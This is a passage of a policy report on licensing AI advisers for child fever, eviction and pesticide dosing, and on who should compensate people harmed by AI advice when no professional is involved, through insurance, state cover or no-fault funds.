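| Fever in children aged 2 months to 5 years | Ask the protocol's questions; time a breath count; calculate a paracetamol dose | Choose an antibiotic or antimalarial; reassure a parent who has not answered every danger-sign question | Any danger sign, a stiff neck, fast breathing, a count the parent cannot complete, or any fever in a malarial area |
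| Eviction for unpaid rent | Check the notice and court dates; explain standard defences; draft the answer | File papers that no lawyer has approved; advise the tenant to settle or move out | A hearing within three days, violence at home, subsidised housing, or documents that conflict |
| Pesticide dose | Convert the label's dose into an amount per tank; suggest control without chemicals | Exceed the label; recommend the most hazardous products; give a dose without the area and volume | An unfamiliar pest, a sick person or animal, bees or open water nearby, or a treatment that has failed |

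The fever licence is useful for calculating doses. A child who should get 150 milligrams of paracetamol needs 6.25 millilitres of a syrup with 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres, but only 3 millilitres of a syrup with 250 milligrams in every 5 millilitres. A parent who gave 6.25 millilitres of the stronger syrup would give about twice the intended dose, so the software has to prompt the parent for the strength on the bottle.

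A limited licence is much less useful for diagnosis. A village worker could treat the 18-month-old in the earlier example for pneumonia and malaria on the spot. The software has no test kit or medicine. In a malarial area every feverish child needs the test, so the software would have to send them all on the day's journey. A parent might reasonably stop using a service that always gives the same answer. The licence would be more useful if a trained drug seller or village worker did the test and counted the breaths, and the software then selected the dose from the protocol. But the state would then be authorising the person and the software together, and would have to check the person's work too.

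For the tenant, the software could compare the notice with the state's rules in minutes. If the notice gave too few days to pay, the software would identify that defence and draft the answer. It would also have to read the summons, because the deadline for a written answer may fall before the hearing. The licence would save a lawyer time, but the lawyer would still have to approve the answer. Legal aid offices often have to turn people away, so the licence should require the company to name an office that has agreed to take its referrals and to show how quickly that office responds.

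The pesticide licence suits software best. If the farmer in the earlier example says the plot usually takes ten tanks instead of five, the software can halve the amount of product per tank, provided the label allows that much water. The farmer supplies every number, and a mistake in the arithmetic is easy to detect. In most countries the service would need no licence to give this advice, though a ministry could offer a voluntary one so that farmers could tell which services it had tested.

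### When an update changes the adviser

A regulator that grants a licence assumes that the holder will stay much the same from one year to the next. An AI service can change overnight when its developer replaces the model, even if the charity that runs the service changes nothing. The new model may be better on average but worse at one thing the licence covers, such as reading Swahili numbers.

The Cicero bill requires companies to keep a record of every version for two years, so that an auditor can replay a patient's case. But the rule exempts parts of the system that the company cannot access, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. A fever service built on such a model could keep its own instructions and still be unable to reproduce an answer it gave. Two years may also be too short for an injured child, because many states let children sue later than adults can. The bill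 requires the company's insurance to last for the period in which patients can sue, plus a year. The records should be kept for the same length of time.

Repeating the full tests after every update would be safe but would take up a lot of doctors' time. At three minutes a case, a doctor needs 12.5 hours to review 250 cases and 62.5 hours to review the 1,250 in Doctronic's first two stages. If the service were updated monthly, reviewing 1,250 cases each time would take 750 hours a year, or nearly 19 working weeks. Annual tests, as Bressman proposes, would take less time but could leave a faulty update in use for months.

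A regulator could require more testing for bigger changes. A new opening time for a clinic needs no test. A new drug list requires an automatic rerun of several hundred stored cases, some kept secret so that the company can't train on them. A new model should go through full review again for the functions that could seriously injure someone. The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices get approval for planned changes in advance, and a licence could work the same way. The deployer would also need a contract requiring the developer to give notice before changing or retiring a model, or would have to run a model whose files it holds itself.

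### Could a small regulator run a licence?

Under the Cicero bill, fees are meant to cover the cost of licensing, but a small state may have few applicants to share that cost. The state's officials would have to judge applications within 90 days, publish benchmarks, audit prescribing patterns and defend every restriction with substantial evidence. A health ministry with a few inspectors could not do this for AI that diagnoses and treats any illness.

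When a regulator is slow to decide on a licence, it would be better to let the applicant continue at its existing level of supervision, so that the delay neither closes the service nor gives it more freedom. India's limited licence for community health providers had no effect for years because the regulator did not issue the rules. Under the Cicero bill, delay would give the applicant a licence without a proper examination.

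A small regulator could also rely on another body for the general testing. Bergman wants a federal office to certify clinical competence while states set the scope of practice and enforce it. The Cicero bill would have states recognise one another's licences, unless the other state's rules protect patients materially less. Recognition saves work but could attract companies to whichever state is easiest to satisfy, and the receiving state would need some expertise to judge whether the other state's protections are materially weaker. A country that relied on a foreign test would still have to check the things that differ locally, such as the language, the medicines in its shops and whether anyone answers the referral number.

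A ministry could manage most of this with a few staff if the licence were as narrow as the pesticide one. The staff would rerun the stored cases after each update, phone a random sample of farmers, and suspend the service if the doses were wrong. A fever licence would also require clinicians to judge the difficult cases and follow up with the children. A ministry that cannot spare those clinicians should not let the software treat children without supervision.

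## Who should pay for harm when no clinician or lawyer carries the liability?

If a doctor follows bad advice from AI and harms a patient, the patient can sue the doctor, who probably has insurance. American liability rules, and several proposals to change them, assume that such a professional is involved. A parent, tenant or farmer who uses AI alone has no professional to sue, so either someone else pays or the user bears the loss.

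### Rules that assume a professional in the middle

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, American courts normally require a drug company to warn doctors about a medicine's risks, but not to warn patients directly. They reason that the doctor knows the patient and can judge which warnings matter. A doctor who fails to pass those warnings on may face a malpractice claim.

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) applies the learned intermediary doctrine to AI. If a program advises a doctor, its developer may be able to use the same defence as a drug company. But when the program advises the patient, there is no intermediary, so the defence fails and the developer owes its duty directly to the patient.

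In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals court held a vaccine manufacturer liable for harm to a patient whose case no doctor had considered individually. A nurse at a county clinic in Texas had given an eight-month-old girl an oral polio vaccine, and the girl developed polio. The court upheld a $200,000 verdict against the manufacturer because the company had not made sure that its warning reached her parents.

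Removing a developer's defence does not ensure that the patient's claim will succeed, however. Etkin and Joralemon consider it unsettled whether product liability, negligence or some other theory would apply. A developer could also argue that it warned the parent by advising a visit to a doctor, even if the family could not reach one.

The doctrine fits AI poorly even when a doctor is present. It assumes that the doctor can evaluate the product, but *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) points out that a language model can support a wrong answer with fluent, invented evidence, which a busy clinician is less able to detect than the developer. Etkin and Joralemon want doctors to ask patients whether they have taken a chatbot's advice about medicines. They cite a 2024 survey in which 21.5% of American adults had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed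 their medicines because of that information. Asking is worthwhile, but it protects only patients who get to a clinic.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

The HeartWise case, in which doctors relied on screening software, shows how much can depend on the contract between a software company and a clinic. In 2015 a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, gave Joshua Sampson, 29, up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software classed each result as normal or abnormal. His mother said that a nurse practitioner then told him he was healthy. After he died of an inherited heart condition, his widow sued.

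In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (May 2023), the Alabama Supreme Court rejected the plaintiff's negligence claim against HeartWise. She said HeartWise had done diagnosis and referral badly, but the contract left those tasks to the clinic's doctors. She had not alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or designed its program carelessly. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a program meant for people in their 50s. The court revived her negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors only because they had never asked the lower court to dismiss it, and it did not decide whether they had been careless.

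Someone using similar software at home could make the same mistake as the clinic and choose a tool that is wrong for their age or illness.

HeartWise still faced a fraud claim over its advertising, which the court revived. In Alabama even an innocent false statement can count as fraud if someone relies on it. This rule could help a parent whose chatbot was advertised as able to recognise serious illness, but the parent would have to prove that the advertisement influenced the decision to use it. Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister, and one judge dissented because nobody could say which of HeartWise's statements he had read. A parent who learned about a chatbot from a neighbour would face the same difficulty.

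### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill that would make the professional's responsibility part of federal law. U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would protect developers from lawsuits over their AI's errors when a licensed professional uses it to serve a client. In return, a developer would have to publish a technical description of the model and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and tell professionals about its known failures. Reckless developers would get no protection. A developer could also lose protection by failing to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version, if that failure caused the harm.

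Senator Cynthia Lummis's office wrote in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that licensed professionals would be "ultimately responsible for the advice" under her bill. The bill leaves claims over other uses to state law, so a parent who consults a chatbot without a professional would keep whatever claim they have now, which may be none.

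The bill would be hard to apply to lay advisers such as Alaska's health aides. It protects developers only when the user exercises "independent professional judgment". An aide holds a federal certificate but follows a manual, so it is unclear whether aides qualify. If a court decided that they did, the developer would be immune, and the federal government, which covers aides' liability, would probably be the only party left to pay.

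The bill would also make serving professionals less of a liability risk for developers than serving home users, which might encourage developers to refuse medical questions from the public. It does not appear to have become law and will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes before then.

### What doctors, hospitals and AI companies want

In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a liability framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The AMA argues that patients are protected only if each is accountable for its own part, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

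In November the association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended and still harm a patient. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). If a hospital, insurer or vendor makes doctors use a particular product, the association wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

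Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well their systems perform, because hospitals cannot easily find the flaws themselves. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He says the healthcare provider is still liable in most states. The companies' position towards the public is clearer from their terms of use, such as OpenAI's, which cap its liability at $100.

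Doctors have a fair complaint if an employer makes them use software they cannot check. But protecting them from liability before anyone else has a duty to pay would leave some patients with no claim. In Alabama, the software company might owe no duty to a patient who could not sue the doctor. A legislature that protects doctors should therefore make the company liable in the same law.

These proposals are mainly about patients who have a doctor. But the association argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. When there is no doctor, that is the developer or the deployer, because the only other candidate is the patient.

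### Six possible payers

| Payer | Working precedent | Incentive | How a poor rural family would be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Product liability for drugs and cars | Strong reason to fix the model | By winning a lawsuit, often against a foreign company |
| Deployer | An employer's liability for its staff | Strong reason to choose and test the model, but little power to change it | By suing a local organisation that may have no money |
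| Compulsory insurer | Motor insurance | Riskier services pay more, if the insurer can measure the risk | From a local policy, perhaps without proving fault |
| State | Federal cover for Alaska's health aides | Reason to supervise, if the responsible ministry bears the cost | Through an administrative claim |
| No-fault fund | The COVAX vaccine scheme | Weak if every company pays the same levy | By submitting a form and medical evidence |
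| User | Disclaimers and Good Samaritan laws | Users take care but often cannot spot bad advice | Only from the family's own insurance, if it has any |

Suppose a chatbot run by a Kenyan charity tells a parent how many millilitres of paracetamol syrup to give a child, but doesn't ask how strong the syrup is. The parent gives twice the intended dose for several days, and the child needs hospital treatment. The hospital bill, travel, lost earnings and compensation for the child's suffering come to $5,000.

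To recover this from an American developer, the family would need a lawyer and a technical expert, who could easily cost more than $5,000. The family might not know what went wrong. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) explains that a claimant may struggle to establish who was at fault, whether the data or the system caused the error, and whether anyone could have foreseen it. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI notes that a bad but opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easier to understand. A developer could then lower its risk of being sued by making its model hard to examine.

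Officials can act where individual claims are too small to pursue. Etkin and Joralemon report that Kentucky's attorney general sued the chatbot company Character.AI in January 2026, the first such case by a state. A penalty from such a case might make a company more careful, but it would not pay the Kenyan child's hospital bill.

The charity is easier for the family to reach than the developer. It also chose the model and should know which syrups the local shops sell, so it is fair to expect it to test the dose calculation. The law could let the family claim from the charity first, and let the charity recover the developer's share afterwards. The charity could not recover that share if it had agreed to indemnify the developer, which is a good reason for lawmakers to restrict indemnity clauses of this kind.

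Sometimes another remedy helps more than money. Having a court reopen an eviction case may help a tenant more than a payment after the tenant has moved out. A farmer who loses a harvest may need seed for the next season long before a lawsuit ends.

### Compulsory insurance

Indian law requires motor vehicles to have insurance for injuries to other people. Since 2022 the family of someone killed in a road accident has been able to claim a fixed 500,000 rupees (under $6,000) from the vehicle's owner or insurer without proving that the driver was careless. A seriously injured person can claim half that amount. Many vehicles are uninsured, but if the vehicle is insured, a poor family with a valid claim can seek payment from an insurer that has the money.

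A country could require AI health services to carry similar cover, with fixed payments for certain injuries. The American doctors' proposal is less complete, because ordinary liability insurance pays only if the company is legally liable. If a court decided, as in Alabama, that the software company owed no duty, its insurer would owe the patient nothing. A law requiring insurance therefore also has to establish the company's duty or guarantee payment regardless of fault.

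Doctronic says it has a "first-of-its-kind" malpractice policy for its prescription renewals, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The company does not seem to have published the policy's limits or exclusions, so it is hard to know how much it protects patients. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts had not yet decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor. Anderson thinks the policy may be a sign that more technology companies will share some liability. That is plausible, but renewals of mostly low-risk drugs are much easier to insure than advice on a child's fever.

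Because one flawed model can harm many people at once, an insurer will probably limit its total payments for any one fault. A government that makes insurance compulsory should decide in advance who pays above that limit.

### The state as payer

The United States covers volunteer health professionals at approved free clinics much as it covers Alaska's health aides. The clinics may not charge patients, and the volunteers need whatever licence or certificate their work requires. A ministry could offer similar cover to a charity's AI service. The government would pay valid claims if the charity kept the service free, used a version the ministry had tested and preserved its records.

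Public payment is fairest when the government has decided to let people use AI without a clinician. A ministry that allows this because it has too few doctors accepts a small risk on behalf of the whole district, and the few people who are harmed should not have to pay for a decision that benefits everyone else.

A health ministry learns where a service fails if claims come to its own office rather than to the finance ministry. But paying claims from a health department's own budget can hurt patients. In South Africa, pending negligence claims against provincial health departments exceeded 100 billion rand by about 2020. The departments paid only a small part of that each year, but that money was no longer available for nurses and medicines.

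South African scholars Dane Bottomley and Donrich Thaldar argue in *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare* (2023) that blaming doctors for harm from medical AI could discourage them from using it, and that product law is a poor fit for systems that keep changing. Strict liability would make compensation simpler but might impose heavy costs on companies. They see more promise in reconciliation than in liability, particularly while new tools are being tested. A process that encourages openness could help a developer find and correct an error, but the patient's family would still need someone to pay the hospital bill.

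### No-fault compensation

Since 1974, New Zealand has used a public fund to pay people injured in accidents, including many injured by medical treatment. Claimants do not have to prove negligence, and they give up most rights to sue for compensation. The scheme depends on national levies and taxes, so a poor country could not easily copy it, but a smaller fund could cover a single kind of harm.

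COVAX, the international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, set up a fund in 2021 to compensate people harmed by the vaccines in 92 countries and territories. Manufacturers had refused to supply vaccines unless governments agreed to cover claims against them. Donors financed the fund through a small levy on each dose, and an insurer's claims company ran it. People with a permanent impairment, or the families of people who had died, could apply online without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer. The payment was based on twelve times the country's annual GDP per person, adjusted for the severity of the injury. Anyone who accepted it gave up the right to sue over the injury.

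Applicants needed a health professional to document the injury, which is a serious obstacle in a village without one. There seems to be little public information on how many people claimed or received money. The scheme shows that donors and an insurer can quickly create a fund for many countries, but it is much weaker evidence that such a fund reaches injured people in remote places.

Causation would be harder to judge for AI advice than for vaccines. A vaccine usually goes to a healthy person, but a parent consults a chatbot because the child is already ill. The fund would have to estimate how the child would have fared with better advice. It could avoid much of this work by paying fixed sums when the injury matched an error on a short list, such as a dose far above the label's limit or a failure to refer a child with a danger sign. The service would have to keep a record of the conversation,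 because a family might lose the phone.

A levy that is the same for every company gives none of them a reason to improve. The fund could charge more to companies with worse records and recover its payments from any company that had been reckless. It should also publish the claims it receives so that other companies can learn from them.

In its 2024 guidance on large AI models in health, the World Health Organization says that injured people should be able to get compensation even when it is hard to work out who was responsible. It mentions no-fault funds as one option. Governments would have to pass their own laws before anyone could claim.

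### Leaving the loss with the user

Good Samaritan laws encourage people to help strangers by protecting the helpers from lawsuits. The conditions vary among American states, but the helper must usually act in good faith, in an emergency and without payment, and the protection does not cover gross negligence. A neighbour who reads a chatbot's instructions aloud to the parent of a child having a seizure might be protected.

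The company behind the chatbot would have a much weaker case for immunity. It offers a planned service to millions of people, most of whom are not in an emergency, and it may earn money from subscriptions or advertising even if this user pays nothing. Unlike a passer-by, it can test its advice and buy insurance beforehand. Extending the immunity to free chatbots would also leave the whole loss with the parent, who is the person least able to check the dose.

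A government could still protect a charity that offers free advice in places with no alternative. If it does so by granting immunity, it should provide another source of compensation.

### A price per consultation

AI companies could argue that liability would force them to stop offering free services. The expected cost of compensation per consultation is the rate of payable injuries multiplied by the average award. Suppose one consultation in 100,000 leads to a payable injury:

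| Average award | Cost per consultation | Yearly cost of a service with 400 consultations a day |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 5 cents | $7,300 |
| $24,000 | 24 cents | $35,040 |
| $500,000 | $5 | $730,000 |

The middle row is roughly the payment for a death under a formula like COVAX's in a country with a GDP per person of $2,000. Legal and administrative costs would add to all these figures, and would double them if they took up half of every dollar collected.

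In the Rwandan study of health workers' questions, a model's answer cost less than half a cent. Adding 5 cents per answer for compensation would raise the cost of the service more than tenfold, though a ministry or donor could still afford it. At $5 per answer, compensation alone would cost nearly as much as a doctor's written answer did in the same study, and few free services could survive without a large subsidy.

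Most injured people never claim. The Harvard Medical Practice Study found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals in 1984 filed a claim. If 2% claimed, awards averaging $500,000 would cost 10 cents a consultation. But the cost would be that low only because 98% of injured people got nothing, which makes this a poor way to compensate them.

Nobody knows the true injury rate. To be 95% confident that it was below one in 100,000, a researcher would need about 300,000 consultations without a payable injury, far more than any published trial of AI advice has covered. The results of the Kenyan trial at Penda's clinics, where clinicians checked the advice, were compatible with a serious injury in as many as one patient in 1,560. At that rate, an average award of $5,000 would cost about $3.20 a consultation. An insurer would therefore probably start with a high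 premium or a low limit on payouts, and revise it as records accumulated.

Liability would therefore not necessarily end free services. Awards at American levels could end them, or lead companies to stop answering medical questions. Modest fixed payments probably would not, as long as serious errors were rare.

If a company pays an award of $5,000 for a serious error in Rwanda and $500,000 for one in the United States, it has much more reason to correct mistakes in English than in Kinyarwanda. A regulator could counter this by setting the same safety requirements everywhere and fining companies that ignore known errors, while keeping compensation affordable.

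Liability law also makes a company pay for the harm its service causes without rewarding it for the harm the service prevents. If 100,000 consultations cause one serious injury and prevent five, the service has made its users safer overall, but the company pays for the one injury and earns nothing for preventing the others. Doctors are in the same position, except that they charge fees. This is a reason to use public money to insure a useful free service, but a weak reason to leave the injured patient uncompensated.

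### When there may be nobody to sue

A ministry can require a foreign company that wants a public contract to appoint a local representative, deposit money in the country and buy insurance that local people can claim on. The EU goes further by making importers or representatives liable for some foreign products. A ministry has less power over a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot on the internet and has no contract with it. It could threaten to block the chatbot, but blocking it would also remove the advice. A small country has little bargaining power, as the vaccine manufacturers' demand for indemnity showed, so several countries might do better to negotiate together.

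A charity is easier to sue but may have few assets. Its donors could pay for insurance as part of the grant, and charities in the same region could buy a policy together. On the assumptions above, a service with 400 consultations a day could expect about three payable injuries every two years. If each cost $5,000, it would be reasonable to expect a donor to cover them. But a single award of $500,000 could close the charity, so it needs the policy before it starts.

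The hardest cases involve open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. If a charity uses such a model to build a service that gives advice about fevers, and offers it under its own name, the charity can be treated as the responsible company. The RISE Act's definition of a developer would include the charity, even if someone else created the model. The original developer may have no contract with the charity, no record of the download and no way to correct a dangerous error in the charity's copy.

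If the parent runs the model directly on a phone, there may be no deployer or insurer to pay compensation. India faces a similar problem with hit-and-run accidents, where nobody can identify the driver. A national fund there pays a fixed 200,000 rupees to the family of anyone killed. Insured AI services could pay a small levy into a similar fund for people harmed by models that no organisation operates. The only record of the advice would probably be on the parent's phone, so the fund would need to give clinics or local officials a simple way to copy it when the family first asked for help.
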